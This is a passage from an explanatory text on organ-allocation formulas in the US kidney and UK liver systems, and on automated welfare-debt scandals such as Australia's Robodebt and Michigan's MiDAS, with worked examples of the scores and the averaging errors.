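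People also objected on grounds of wealth and race, because a rule that rewards long survival favours people who were healthier to begin with, and in the United States these are more often white and well-off. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson said that LYFT had particularly appealed to doctors who thought one person's year of life should count the same as another's. But kidney failure is far more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, partly because of unequal access to medical care. Maximising life years would therefore penalise people for not having received care.

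### Complexity or fairness?

The network's official reasons for dropping LYFT did not include any of this. The 2012 proposal reported complaints that LYFT used too many variables and that a patient's priority could change greatly from one offer to the next. Such changes would have been a problem for hospitals, because patients need up-to-date tests before surgery, and hospitals with long lists may keep tests current only for patients likely to get a kidney within a year or so. Under LYFT, hospitals couldn't have told who those patients were.

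Robinson says that objections like Grawe's were part of the reason. Both accounts can be true, but what happened to the plans that followed LYFT suggests that complexity wasn't the only problem.

| Plan | How it would have worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT | Rank all patients by the years they would gain from each kidney | Dropped as too complex and unpredictable |
| Quality bands | Put patients into five groups by LYFT score and kidneys into five groups by quality, then match the groups | Dropped because some groups would wait much longer than others |
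| Age matching | Give priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age | Dropped as possible age discrimination |
| Top 20% matching | Give the best fifth of kidneys to the fifth of adults likely to live longest | Took effect in 2014 |

Quality bands kept the LYFT score in a much coarser form, but failed on fairness because of differences in waiting times. Age matching appealed because anyone could follow it. The network issued a formal request for information on LYFT in September 2008 and held a second forum in St Louis in January 2009. Participants, including patient groups and surgeons' societies, recommended age matching in response to complaints about complexity. In February 2011 the network published a plan based on it.

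In August 2011 the network was told that its age-matching plan might break the Age Discrimination Act, which restricts the use of age in programmes that receive federal money, because it treated age as an arbitrary dividing line. The network took legal advice and dropped the plan because of this objection, not because of a public outcry. According to Robinson, age matching would have changed which kidney each patient got but left their overall chance of a transplant roughly the same, so it would have avoided the effect that had angered people in Dallas.

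### The compromise

The adopted rule uses two scores. The *kidney donor profile index* (KDPI) uses facts about the donor, such as age, weight, diabetes and cause of death, to estimate the risk that the kidney will fail, and expresses that risk as a percentile. A kidney with a KDPI of 90% has a higher estimated risk than 90% of the kidneys recovered in the previous year, so the fifth with the lowest estimated risk are those at 20% or below.

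*Estimated post-transplant survival* (EPTS) scores the patient on four facts: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous organ transplant. A low score means a long predicted life. The formula in the 2012 proposal is equivalent to:

EPTS = 0.047A + 0.398T + 0.315 ln(D + 1) + 0.130N

and a patient with diabetes also gets

1.262 − 0.015A − 0.237T − 0.099 ln(D + 1) − 0.348N

*A* is the patient's number of years over age 25, and *D* is years on dialysis. *T* is 1 if the patient has had a transplant before and 0 if not. *N* is 1 if the patient has not started dialysis and 0 if they have.

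| | Fay | Gil |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.047 × 29 = 1.363 | 0.047 × 15 = 0.705 |
| Dialysis | 0.130 (not started) | 0.315 × ln 4 = 0.437 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1.262 − 0.225 − 0.137 = 0.900 |
| EPTS | **1.49** | **2.04** |

Fay ranks ahead of Gil despite being 14 years older. The network derived the formula from a standard survival model, in which the difference between two patients' scores gives the ratio of their death rates. Gil's predicted death rate after a transplant is e^(2.04 − 1.49), or about 1.7, times Fay's. Without diabetes, Gil would score 1.14 and rank ahead of her.

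In the LYFT example, Gil came first for the long-lasting kidney. EPTS reverses the order because it predicts only how long patients will live after a transplant, not how long they would live without one. Gil would do badly on dialysis, which counts strongly in Gil's favor under LYFT but which EPTS ignores. The change made the score simpler and steadier, but it also changed the objective from the years a kidney adds to the years its recipient lives. The British liver score does subtract survival without a transplant.

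Time on dialysis also worsens a patient's EPTS score while moving the patient up the queue. For someone without diabetes, going from one year on dialysis to five adds 0.35 to the score, as much as being about seven years older. The same four years give the patient four more points in the queue.

EPTS is not very accurate. Given two recipients, it correctly picks the one who will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figure for the American liver score was 87%. Using every relevant factor the network had on record would have raised the kidney figure only to about 71%, so limiting EPTS to four factors lost little accuracy. The network therefore used EPTS only to divide adults into a top 20% and a bottom 80%, rather than to rank them. Two nearly identical patients can still fall on opposite sides of the line.

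The best 20% of kidneys go first to patients whose antibodies rule out almost every donor. They then go, in order, to patients in the top 20% for predicted survival who have the closest tissue match, people who once donated an organ, local children, other local adults in the top 20%, and everyone else. Patients in the same group are ranked by points, with one point for each year of waiting. For the other 80% of kidneys, the rule does not use an adult's predicted survival.

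Several other changes had nothing to do with maximising life years. The network backdated the waiting clock to a patient's first day of dialysis. It also gave far more priority to patients whose antibodies made them hard to match. In 2010 the hardest to match received a compatible offer about once every 11 years on average, compared with about 17 offers a year for patients without such antibodies.

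### What the 8,380 life years measure

The network forecast that the new rules would add 8,380 years of life annually. It got this figure by multiplying the simulated number of transplants by the median number of years that recipients would live afterwards:

- old rules: 11,531 × 11.82 = 136,296
- new rules: 11,365 × 12.73 = 144,676

These totals include years that the recipients would have lived on dialysis anyway. The same simulations estimated how much longer recipients would live than if they had stayed on the list, and the median gain rose only from 5.01 years to 5.27. Multiplying that increase in the same way gives about 2,100 years, a quarter of the advertised 8,380. Most of the 8,380 therefore comes from giving kidneys to people who would have lived longer in any case.

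Later monitoring provides more evidence about who received kidneys than about how long they lived. Robinson showed that transplant rates for different racial groups on the waiting list moved closer together after 2014, a change he links to the backdated clock. The life-year forecast is harder to check. The network warned in 2012 that before-and-after comparisons would need caution because donor supply, survival rates and medical practice would all be changing at the same time.

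### Robinson's verdict

The public meetings turned the network away from maximising life years, and the final rule kept older patients' overall chances of a transplant about the same. Robinson admires the process, though he admits that nobody got exactly what they wanted. He found that patients, doctors and analysts changed one another's minds about what would be fair, whereas he had expected public participation to work like a survey of views people already held.

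He gives much of the credit to the work that made the argument possible. Staff wrote plain-language summaries and charted who would gain and lose. A separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analysed the results, so the organisation running the system was not evaluating its own work. Publishing the source code alone would not have let a traffic engineer challenge the forecast.

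Choosing patients without a formula had also gone badly. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor at a Seattle hospital, could keep patients on dialysis for years but had only four machines. A committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose who would get treatment. When the public found out, people objected that the committee had no clear rules and seemed to favour men who supported families, and it closed down. Robinson calls numbers a "moral anesthetic" because a points total can hide that someone has lost a chance to live, but he thinks they can also help people make a choice that has no good answer.

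He acknowledges gaps in the process. The public debate barely touched on geography, although kidneys went first to patients in the same local zone and a person's chances could be several times better in one state than another. The debate also did not address who gets onto the waiting list. Regulators judge hospitals by how their transplant patients fare, which gives hospitals a reason to turn away patients who may do badly. Attending meetings takes time and money, and the network did little to help poorer patients take part. A court later settled other important questions in a few days.

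The Dallas meeting is also limited as evidence of public opinion because the people in the room already had some connection with transplants. Those who stood to gain most from LYFT included people who were healthy in 2007 and whose kidneys would fail in their twenties, and they had no reason to attend.

The reform took about a decade, from 2004 to 2014. A rough estimate based on the network's own forecast is that having the final rule ready seven years earlier, at the time of the Dallas forum, would have produced about 59,000 more years of life after transplant, or about 15,000 counting only years gained over staying on the list. These figures are upper limits, since nobody had designed the final rule in 2007. Public argument also doesn't explain all of the delay. More than two and a half years passed between the St Louis forum, where age matching came up, and the legal objection that ended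 age matching. Earlier legal advice might have saved most of that time.

### Taking race out of the scores

The reformers left two uses of race in place. One was in the donor index, where the 2012 proposal openly listed a coefficient of 0.179 for African American donors. This raised the estimated risk of kidney failure by about 20%, as much as adding 14 years to the age of a donor between 18 and 50. The network removed race and hepatitis C from the index in its 2024 revision.

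The other was in how patients' kidney function was measured. Adults who are not yet on dialysis can start their waiting time when their estimated function falls to 20 or below, on a scale where healthy kidneys score around 100. Laboratories commonly used equations that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result. One of these, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 was therefore recorded as 20.9 and could not start waiting time.

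The board voted unanimously in December 2022 to restore affected patients' lost waiting time, according to OPTN (2022), and the change took effect the following month. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates. Rates have since begun to fall again, and experts point to the difficulty of getting onto the list.

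A proposed class action accuses UNOS, which runs the matching software, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use a race adjustment when estimating kidney function. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports the organisation's reply that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate kidney function. The reply shows how the adjustment could last through a decade of public scrutiny, because the debate was about how the network should rank patients, while the estimate that determined when their waiting time began came from a laboratory's equation.

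### Continuous distribution

The network's next reform would replace its groups with a single score for each patient. Under *continuous distribution*, a patient just outside a category, such as the top 20%, would no longer rank behind everyone in it. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists ten attributes that would add to the score, including medical urgency, difficulty of matching, waiting time, expected survival and distance. Each has its own scale. For distance, a patient would get full points within 50 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, 85% of them at 250 miles and 25% at 500. The network would decide how much weight each attribute carried. It began in 2021 by asking the public to rank the priorities, and later brought in researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to model different weights.

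In 2012 the network said it might extend survival matching beyond the top 20% if it worked. The kidney committee later considered doing this under continuous distribution but decided against it. According to minutes from July 2025 (OPTN, 2025), the reasons were that both scores might be too weak to use across their whole range and that patients in the middle might lose access.

The system has not come into use. In September 2023 the board told the committee to work on reducing the number of kidneys discarded and of organs given outside the official ranking. Nearly one in five transplanted organs went outside the ranking in 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* (2026). From 1 July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, halted new work on continuous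 distribution until the network had dealt with this problem. One committee member said the network could have done both at the same time.

The project was still on hold in November 2025, according to the committee's minutes (OPTN, 2025). The network already allocates lungs by continuous distribution, and in February 2026 its executive committee had the implementation of an emergency lung policy on its agenda (OPTN, 2026). In April 2026 the board heard that fewer organs were being allocated outside the ranking, but that parts of the work to fix the problem were unfinished or paused (OPTN, 2026).

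## Why did a UK liver score built to save life years pass over younger patients?

The British liver score has shifted livers from younger patients to older ones, mainly because it ignores survival beyond five years. Like LYFT, the American life-years formula for kidneys, it subtracts a patient's expected survival without a transplant from their expected survival with one. American planners dropped LYFT partly because it would have shifted kidneys from older patients to younger ones.

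### How the score works

Until March 2018, the UK offered most donated livers to transplant centres by region, and doctors at each centre chose the recipient, mainly by need. They could estimate need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a short formula based on a few blood tests. The 2018 reform replaced it with a complicated formula that applied to the whole country.

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the service set up a working group in November 2013 and asked it to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joined the list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes simulations that compared ranking patients by need, by survival after transplant and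 by the gain from transplant. Ranking by gain did best, and the group recommended it in November 2014.

The result, the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and the type and severity of the disease, and seven about the donor. One statistical model, M1, predicts how long the patient would live on the waiting list. Another, M2, predicts how long the patient would live with this particular liver. Both count only days within the next five years, so neither can exceed 1,826:

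TBS = days with this liver (M2) − days without a transplant (M1)

When a liver becomes available, the software calculates this score for every patient of a suitable blood group and weight, and the liver is offered to the patient with the highest score. Although the scheme aims to maximise total benefit, it allocates about one liver in ten differently. A random draw assigns these livers to a separate list of people with less common conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time.

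M1 is the harder model to build. Its first version used the records of 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. Many of them left the data when they got a transplant, often when they were sickest, which makes waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list. But they had little data for later years, because few patients are still waiting after two years. When NHS Blood and Transplant revised the models in 2021, its statisticians replaced the underlying survival curve with one they had estimated partly from other registries.

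### Why older patients come out ahead

In 2024 researchers tested how the score treats age. They studied 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002 and who were ill enough for the UK waiting list. They combined these patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data and calculated the formula's prediction for each person. Patients aged 60 and over were as ill as those aged 25 to 49 by the British, European and American measures of severity. The median score on the British measure, UKELD, was 56 in both groups.

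| Median prediction | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Difference | 1,336 days | 712 days |

(The median scores themselves were 1,317 and 706. They differ a little from the bottom row because the median of a set of differences is not the difference between two medians.)

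Predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days between the two groups. Predicted survival without one differs by 598 days, which accounts for about 96% of the older group's lead. The younger patients score lower because the formula predicts they will survive longer on the list and doesn't count anything after the fifth year.

The two groups' scores hardly overlapped. Three-quarters of the older patients scored at least 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger ones scored 1,095 or less. An older patient could score high enough to probably get a liver with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high. The American and European formulas did not favour either age group.

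These are modelled scores from one hospital's patients, not a record of who received livers. But waiting times also suggest that younger patients were at a disadvantage. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60. By 2023 the gap between younger and older patients was 156 days.

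### What a longer horizon would change

Suppose the score kept counting after the fifth year. This example assumes that 85% of recipients in both age groups are alive five years after the operation, which is about the British average. After that, older recipients die at a steady rate of 7% a year and younger ones at 2%. It also assumes that nobody lives beyond five years without a transplant. The two death rates are invented, and the calculation treats the medians above as if they were averages.

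| Counting stops after | Gain, aged 60 and over | Gain, aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 years | 7.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 20 years | 11.6 years | 13.0 years |
| 30 years | 13.7 years | 18.7 years |

The order reverses after about 15 years. Some younger patients would live past the five years without a transplant, which might reduce their gain by half a year, but it would still be larger at 20 years.

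In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations noted that more data had become available since the designers chose a five-year horizon, and asked for more weight on later years. On these assumptions, the ten-year row shows that doubling the horizon would not have been enough. Even if older recipients died at a rate of 20% a year after the fifth year, they would still be ahead of younger ones at ten years. To reverse the order, the score would have to forecast survival much further ahead than its designers had records for.

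People care about years of life gained, but the models predict days alive over the next five years (1,826 days), which is a clear case of target-construct mismatch. Even if both models were perfectly accurate, the ranking would still be wrong as a ranking of life years gained. More accurate blood tests or a larger sample of patients wouldn't fix this, though they might help with the SOFA scores that misjudged who would survive Covid-19.

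Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make this argument in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, as part of a wider critique of predictive decisions about people. They report that the designers chose a five-year period because those data were "readily available". They think the public and many experts look for unfairness in a formula's inputs, when the choice of what to predict often matters more. NHS Blood and Transplant publicised the 28 inputs.

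Whether the score has a mismatch depends on which of the scheme's two official aims comes first. Someone who cares more about preventing deaths on the waiting list than about saving life years has no reason to object to the five-year limit, because a patient with 263 days left is in more danger than one with 861. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, answered the criticism on these grounds, telling BBC News that the scheme must prevent deaths on the list and "transplant those who are most in need". That is a respectable aim, but the designers had tested ranking by need and decided against it.

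### The warning of 2015

Three years before the scheme started, a patient group warned in a submission quoted by Narayanan and colleagues that the five-year cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that children and very small adults had their own priority for small livers, while young adults would have to compete with everyone else. The group also raised concerns that changing the cap would not address. It argued that long waits deprived young people of careers and families, and that they had "not yet had the chance to live their lives".

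NHS Blood and Transplant had therefore received a correct warning during its consultation. Narayanan and colleagues could not tell why the warning did not change the 2018 version or the 2022 update. Perhaps the developers did not realise how large the effect would be. In a 2024 paper, the developers listed the five-year cap among the score's limitations but did not mention its effect on younger patients.

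A chart like the one American analysts showed in Dallas would have helped. A British patient could object to the cap in principle, but the objection would have been harder to dismiss alongside a forecast that people under 50 would score about half as much as people over 60.

### Cancer patients

Monitoring did reveal a different fault. For the first three years, the score rarely directed livers to patients with liver cancer. All else being equal, the formula predicted that people with cancer would live *longer* on the waiting list than people without it.

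The designers had not written this in as an assumption. It came from fitting separate survival models for patients with and without cancer. In the original data, the cancer patients had much better blood results, and 96% of them were living at home when they joined the list, compared with 83% of the others. Each model looked reasonable alone, so the absurdity appeared only when someone changed an imaginary patient's diagnosis and compared the two forecasts.

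The forecasts' baseline survival curve also changed a great deal depending on which registration year the statisticians used as a reference, as NHS Blood and Transplant explained in 2021. The original score treated every new patient with cancer as though they had joined the list in 2009 and every other new patient as though they had joined in 2006, then ranked them all against one another. The cancer model used complete records for only 660 people, compared with 3,859 for the non-cancer model.

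A working group started on the problem in November 2019. It ran 14 simulations, checking the number of deaths, the total life years and how often a cancer patient ranked first. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the scheme began. A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a published partial defence of the scheme, that younger people with cancer tend to have stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That is a reason for caution about early transplants, but it does not mean that a tumour improves survival on the waiting list.

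The committees could also override their own statistical results. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that in May 2023 they set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the model for patients without cancer, although it was statistically significant. They did not do the same for age. The review also records a software error in September 2019, when an untested change went live by accident along with new kidney and pancreas schemes. For eight days, it altered how many patients appeared on the liver rankings.

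### Sarah Meredith and the missing appeal

Most people on the transplant list knew nothing of this until 2023. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and a rare complication that was destroying her liver, had joined the list in July 2021. She moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital and kept her phone on for two years, but no call came. BBC News reported her case in 2023, and the Financial Times centred an investigation on it that November.

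According to the newspaper's account, as Narayanan and colleagues retell it, Meredith found out by accident that a formula would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked. When she asked the health service to explain, staff told her repeatedly that she would not understand. She learned that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal.

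Meredith did understand the formula, with the help of an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. It works out a Transplant Benefit Score from a patient's details, and she used it to see how the formula treated people of her age. Patients can understand the formula in this way without following the survival models, because they only need to know how it scores their own case and how the score would change if one fact were different.

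The scheme had almost no *contestability*, meaning a person's ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. New York's ventilator guidelines at least let a family appeal on procedural grounds. In the liver scheme, a doctor could turn down a liver on a patient's behalf but could not obtain one that the scheme had allocated to someone else. Doctors refused livers fairly often. Between 2018 and September 2025, the scheme offered at least 11 livers each to 69 patients, and offered one patient 34.

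Some younger patients could get a liver without relying on the score, because local doctors choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. In *NLOS*, its reply to the official review, the charity PSC Support calls these livers a "lifeline" for some patients whom the national ranking had disadvantaged. But they are about twice as likely to fail, and they made up 52% of the livers offered in the scheme's first seven and a half years but only 26% of those transplanted. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that surgeons transplanted 39% of the livers offered from these donors in the first half of 2025–26, up from 17% in 2019–20, with the spread of a technique that restores the blood supply to organs before removal. As the technique spreads further, local doctors, rather than the score, will choose the recipients of a growing share of livers.

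Some complaints were about who was to blame for their disease, rather than about horizons or appeals. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told BBC News that younger patients were often born with their disease or developed it early, and that it was "not something they've done through drinking, drugs, or lifestyle". Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients found the bias unfair for the same reason. A formula that adds up survival doesn't consider whether patients caused their disease. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to set the size of a penalty for drinking, and suspect that totals are preferred partly because they are easier to agree on. Age is also only a rough guide to blame, since many older patients did not cause their disease either.

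Trivedi also said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill". The 2024 study found a serious but less absolute barrier. Many younger patients had to be extremely ill before the score favoured them.

### The case for the score

At first the scheme did what its designers most wanted. Allen and colleagues, some of whom developed it, compared patients before and after March 2018. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and people lived longer from the day they joined it. Survival after the operation did not get worse, as it might have if the score had been sending livers to people too ill to benefit. The 2024 modelling study, though critical of the scheme, reports that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became equal across age groups. Older patients had previously died on the list more often than younger ones.

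There is also a good argument for letting a patient with 861 days left go second. The subtraction compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, but a younger patient who misses today's liver may get another next year, while the older patient will probably be dead by then. Giving today's liver to the older patient may save both. However, Heaton described younger patients getting visibly sicker on the list, which makes the operation less likely to succeed, and some die without one. The younger patient's turn may also never come, because a new patient of 60 with a higher score can always join the list.

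Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, argued in the scheme's favour that helping any one group will "inevitably disadvantage another". About 700 people were waiting for a liver in 2023, and 69 had died waiting the previous year. No formula would have produced more livers. But Menon's argument applies equally to every allocation rule, so it gives no reason to prefer this one and does not answer the complaint that it fails in its aim of saving life years.

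Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the survival gains came from assessing need better, or from the move to a national list, which would have helped very ill patients in badly served regions. The 2018 reform changed the formula and moved to a national list on the same day, so before-and-after figures cannot separate their effects. The improvement also looks less secure over a longer period. In NHS Blood and Transplant's own review, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and between 6% and 12% in the years since. Covid-19 disrupted some of that later period, and for 15 weeks in 2020 the service suspended the score and let centres choose among their most urgent patients.

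### The review of 2025

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a review and asked patients, through the British Liver Trust and other charities, whether the scheme should continue. The seven organisations that replied jointly in April 2025 accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but their members' testimony was about the time spent waiting. One person who had a transplant at 39 had waited more than three years, and by the second year was too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide in case life on the list got worse. The score counts only days alive, so it gives those years the same weight as years in good health.

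The service presented draft recommendations at two webinars on 23 September 2025. PSC Support replied six days later. It represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. Its reply sets out the main proposals:

- a score for need, which would add quality of life and other clinical facts to UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
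- a simpler system, with a tool for calculating a patient's priority
- an appeals process for individual patients
- extra points for people whose diagnosis the standard score serves badly

The draft also acknowledged that no well-tested tools existed for measuring quality of life in these patients, so the change that matters most to many of them may take the longest. PSC Support wanted appeals to start at once, and argued that patients would have to be able to see their scores for appeals to work.

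A score for need would no longer add up life years, the purpose that had set the scheme apart, and by itself it would do little for younger patients. Nearly all of the older group's lead comes from the forecast of survival without a transplant, so ranking by that forecast alone would leave the order much as it is. The proposal on age would help younger patients more. Older and younger patients in the Edinburgh study had the same median UKELD, so a score based on blood tests, with no penalty for being young, would treat the two groups about equally. If the forecasts are right, some older patients would then die who would have lived under the present scheme.

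The American kidney network also retreated from maximising life years, but did so before its rule took effect. The British service used its formula for seven years before doing the same, and was slow to change it. PSC Support complained that changes the service's advisers had agreed had still not been made after more than five years.

By December 2025 the review committee had finished, and Manas, the service's medical director for transplantation, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, worked on the 2024 study of age, so a published critic of the score now shares responsibility for replacing it. Manas gave no date for a new score. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by transplant benefit.

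### Children and adult hearts

The service moved further on hearts. Its heart rules sorted patients by urgency and by whether they were adults, small adults or children, without using a predicted gain. Children ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older. Few children become donors, so older children and teenagers depend on adult hearts of a suitable size. Doctors at Great Ormond Street, the London children's hospital, asked for a review, which led to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025).

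On 2 December 2026 the service announced that urgently ill children would get priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that these children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults, and that the issue had come up in parliament in late November. NHS Blood and Transplant expects the change to increase heart transplants for children by a third. Because the new rule does not add donors, some adults will wait longer for a heart.

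## How did automated welfare debts and fraud accusations become national scandals?

Three governments used automatic rules to demand money from people who had often done nothing wrong, and left them to prove it. Australia's Robodebt unlawfully billed about 433,000 benefit recipients. Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and the Dutch tax office reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit from parents over small gaps in their paperwork. The money in these cases went to the state, whereas a liver that a formula denies to one patient goes to another.

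### Robodebt: a year's pay in 26 equal slices

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report every two weeks. Tax office records show how much an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. From July 2015, Robodebt's software divided that total evenly between the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings while on benefit. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

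| | What happened | What averaging produced |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$550 | A$100 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The person's reports match the tax record, since 13 fortnights at A$2,000 come to A$26,000, and nothing in that record suggests that they hid income. The whole debt comes from dividing the annual total evenly across 26 fortnights.

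Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people on benefits often have casual or seasonal work. Students are an obvious problem because the tax and academic years don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Whiteford warned about the method in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

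Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement with the victims in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, about A$4,000 a person. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people, sometimes through private debt collectors or by taking their tax refunds.

Some recipients had been overpaid, but averaging could not identify which ones. Of roughly 648,000 people covered by the case, about 202,000 had debts that the government had largely calculated from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied, and Murphy thought their claims would probably fail.

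### Warnings that changed nothing

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law because the law required actual fortnightly income. A note to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. The Cabinet proposal a few weeks later said that it wouldn't, and left out averaging. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Scott Morrison, then the minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal position had reversed.

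As complaints mounted, volunteers collected recipients' stories on a website called #NotMyDebt, and the government paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. It resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, relied on false information and concluded that April that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The commission classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people, including Morrison. It did not refer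 Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear key parts of the evidence.

By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 individual cases. The government neither changed its method nor appealed, though an appeal would have let a court settle the question for everyone. Murphy thought the government could have avoided the hardship by doing either. Few recipients could have learned of these rulings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-level decisions on social security.

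The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, finally advised in September 2019 that the averaging did not comply with the law. A legal aid service had brought a test case for Deanna Amato, and on 27 November the government agreed to a court declaration that her debt was invalid. In 2020 it cancelled all debts that relied on averaging and promised refunds. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June.

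### What the victims have received

The class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, settled in November 2020 for A$112 million on top of the refunds. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, that left about A$260 for each of the roughly 394,000 people who qualified, mostly as interest on money the government should never have taken. In approving the deal, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and cited the saying that a "stuff up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

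The Royal Commission then obtained evidence that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Two claimants, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used this material in 2024 to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to argue misfeasance in public office, roughly meaning that an official knowingly or recklessly abused their power and caused harm. The government agreed to settle in 2025, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

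Under the second settlement, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Anyone from whom it collected an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss. People who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Claimants who want more can ask for an individual assessment, with limits of A$20,000 for most kinds of distress and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also newly covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

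Claimants have heard conflicting payment dates. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that payments would arrive before the end of the year, but the court projected February 2027 for the fixed payments and July 2028 for individual claims. Parliament passed a law that month to protect the payments from tax and benefit deductions. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports a continuing dispute over the share due to the company that financed the case, which Beach had set at A$35 million.

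SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to add two settlements, totalling A$660.5 million, to A$1.763 billion of cancelled debts, about A$1 billion of which the government had never collected. The settlement total excludes the cost of running the scheme and then undoing it. The government had expected the package to save A$1.7 billion.

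### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 and cut hundreds of jobs at about the same time. The software compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and issued a finding of fraud if it received no satisfactory answer within about ten days.

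Some of these differences arose because the agency averaged income, as Robodebt did. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. A person who earned US$1,300 a week for five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned US$500 in every week, including the eight weeks on benefit. Others could be matters of opinion, as when a worker described leaving a job as a layoff and the employer called it a resignation.

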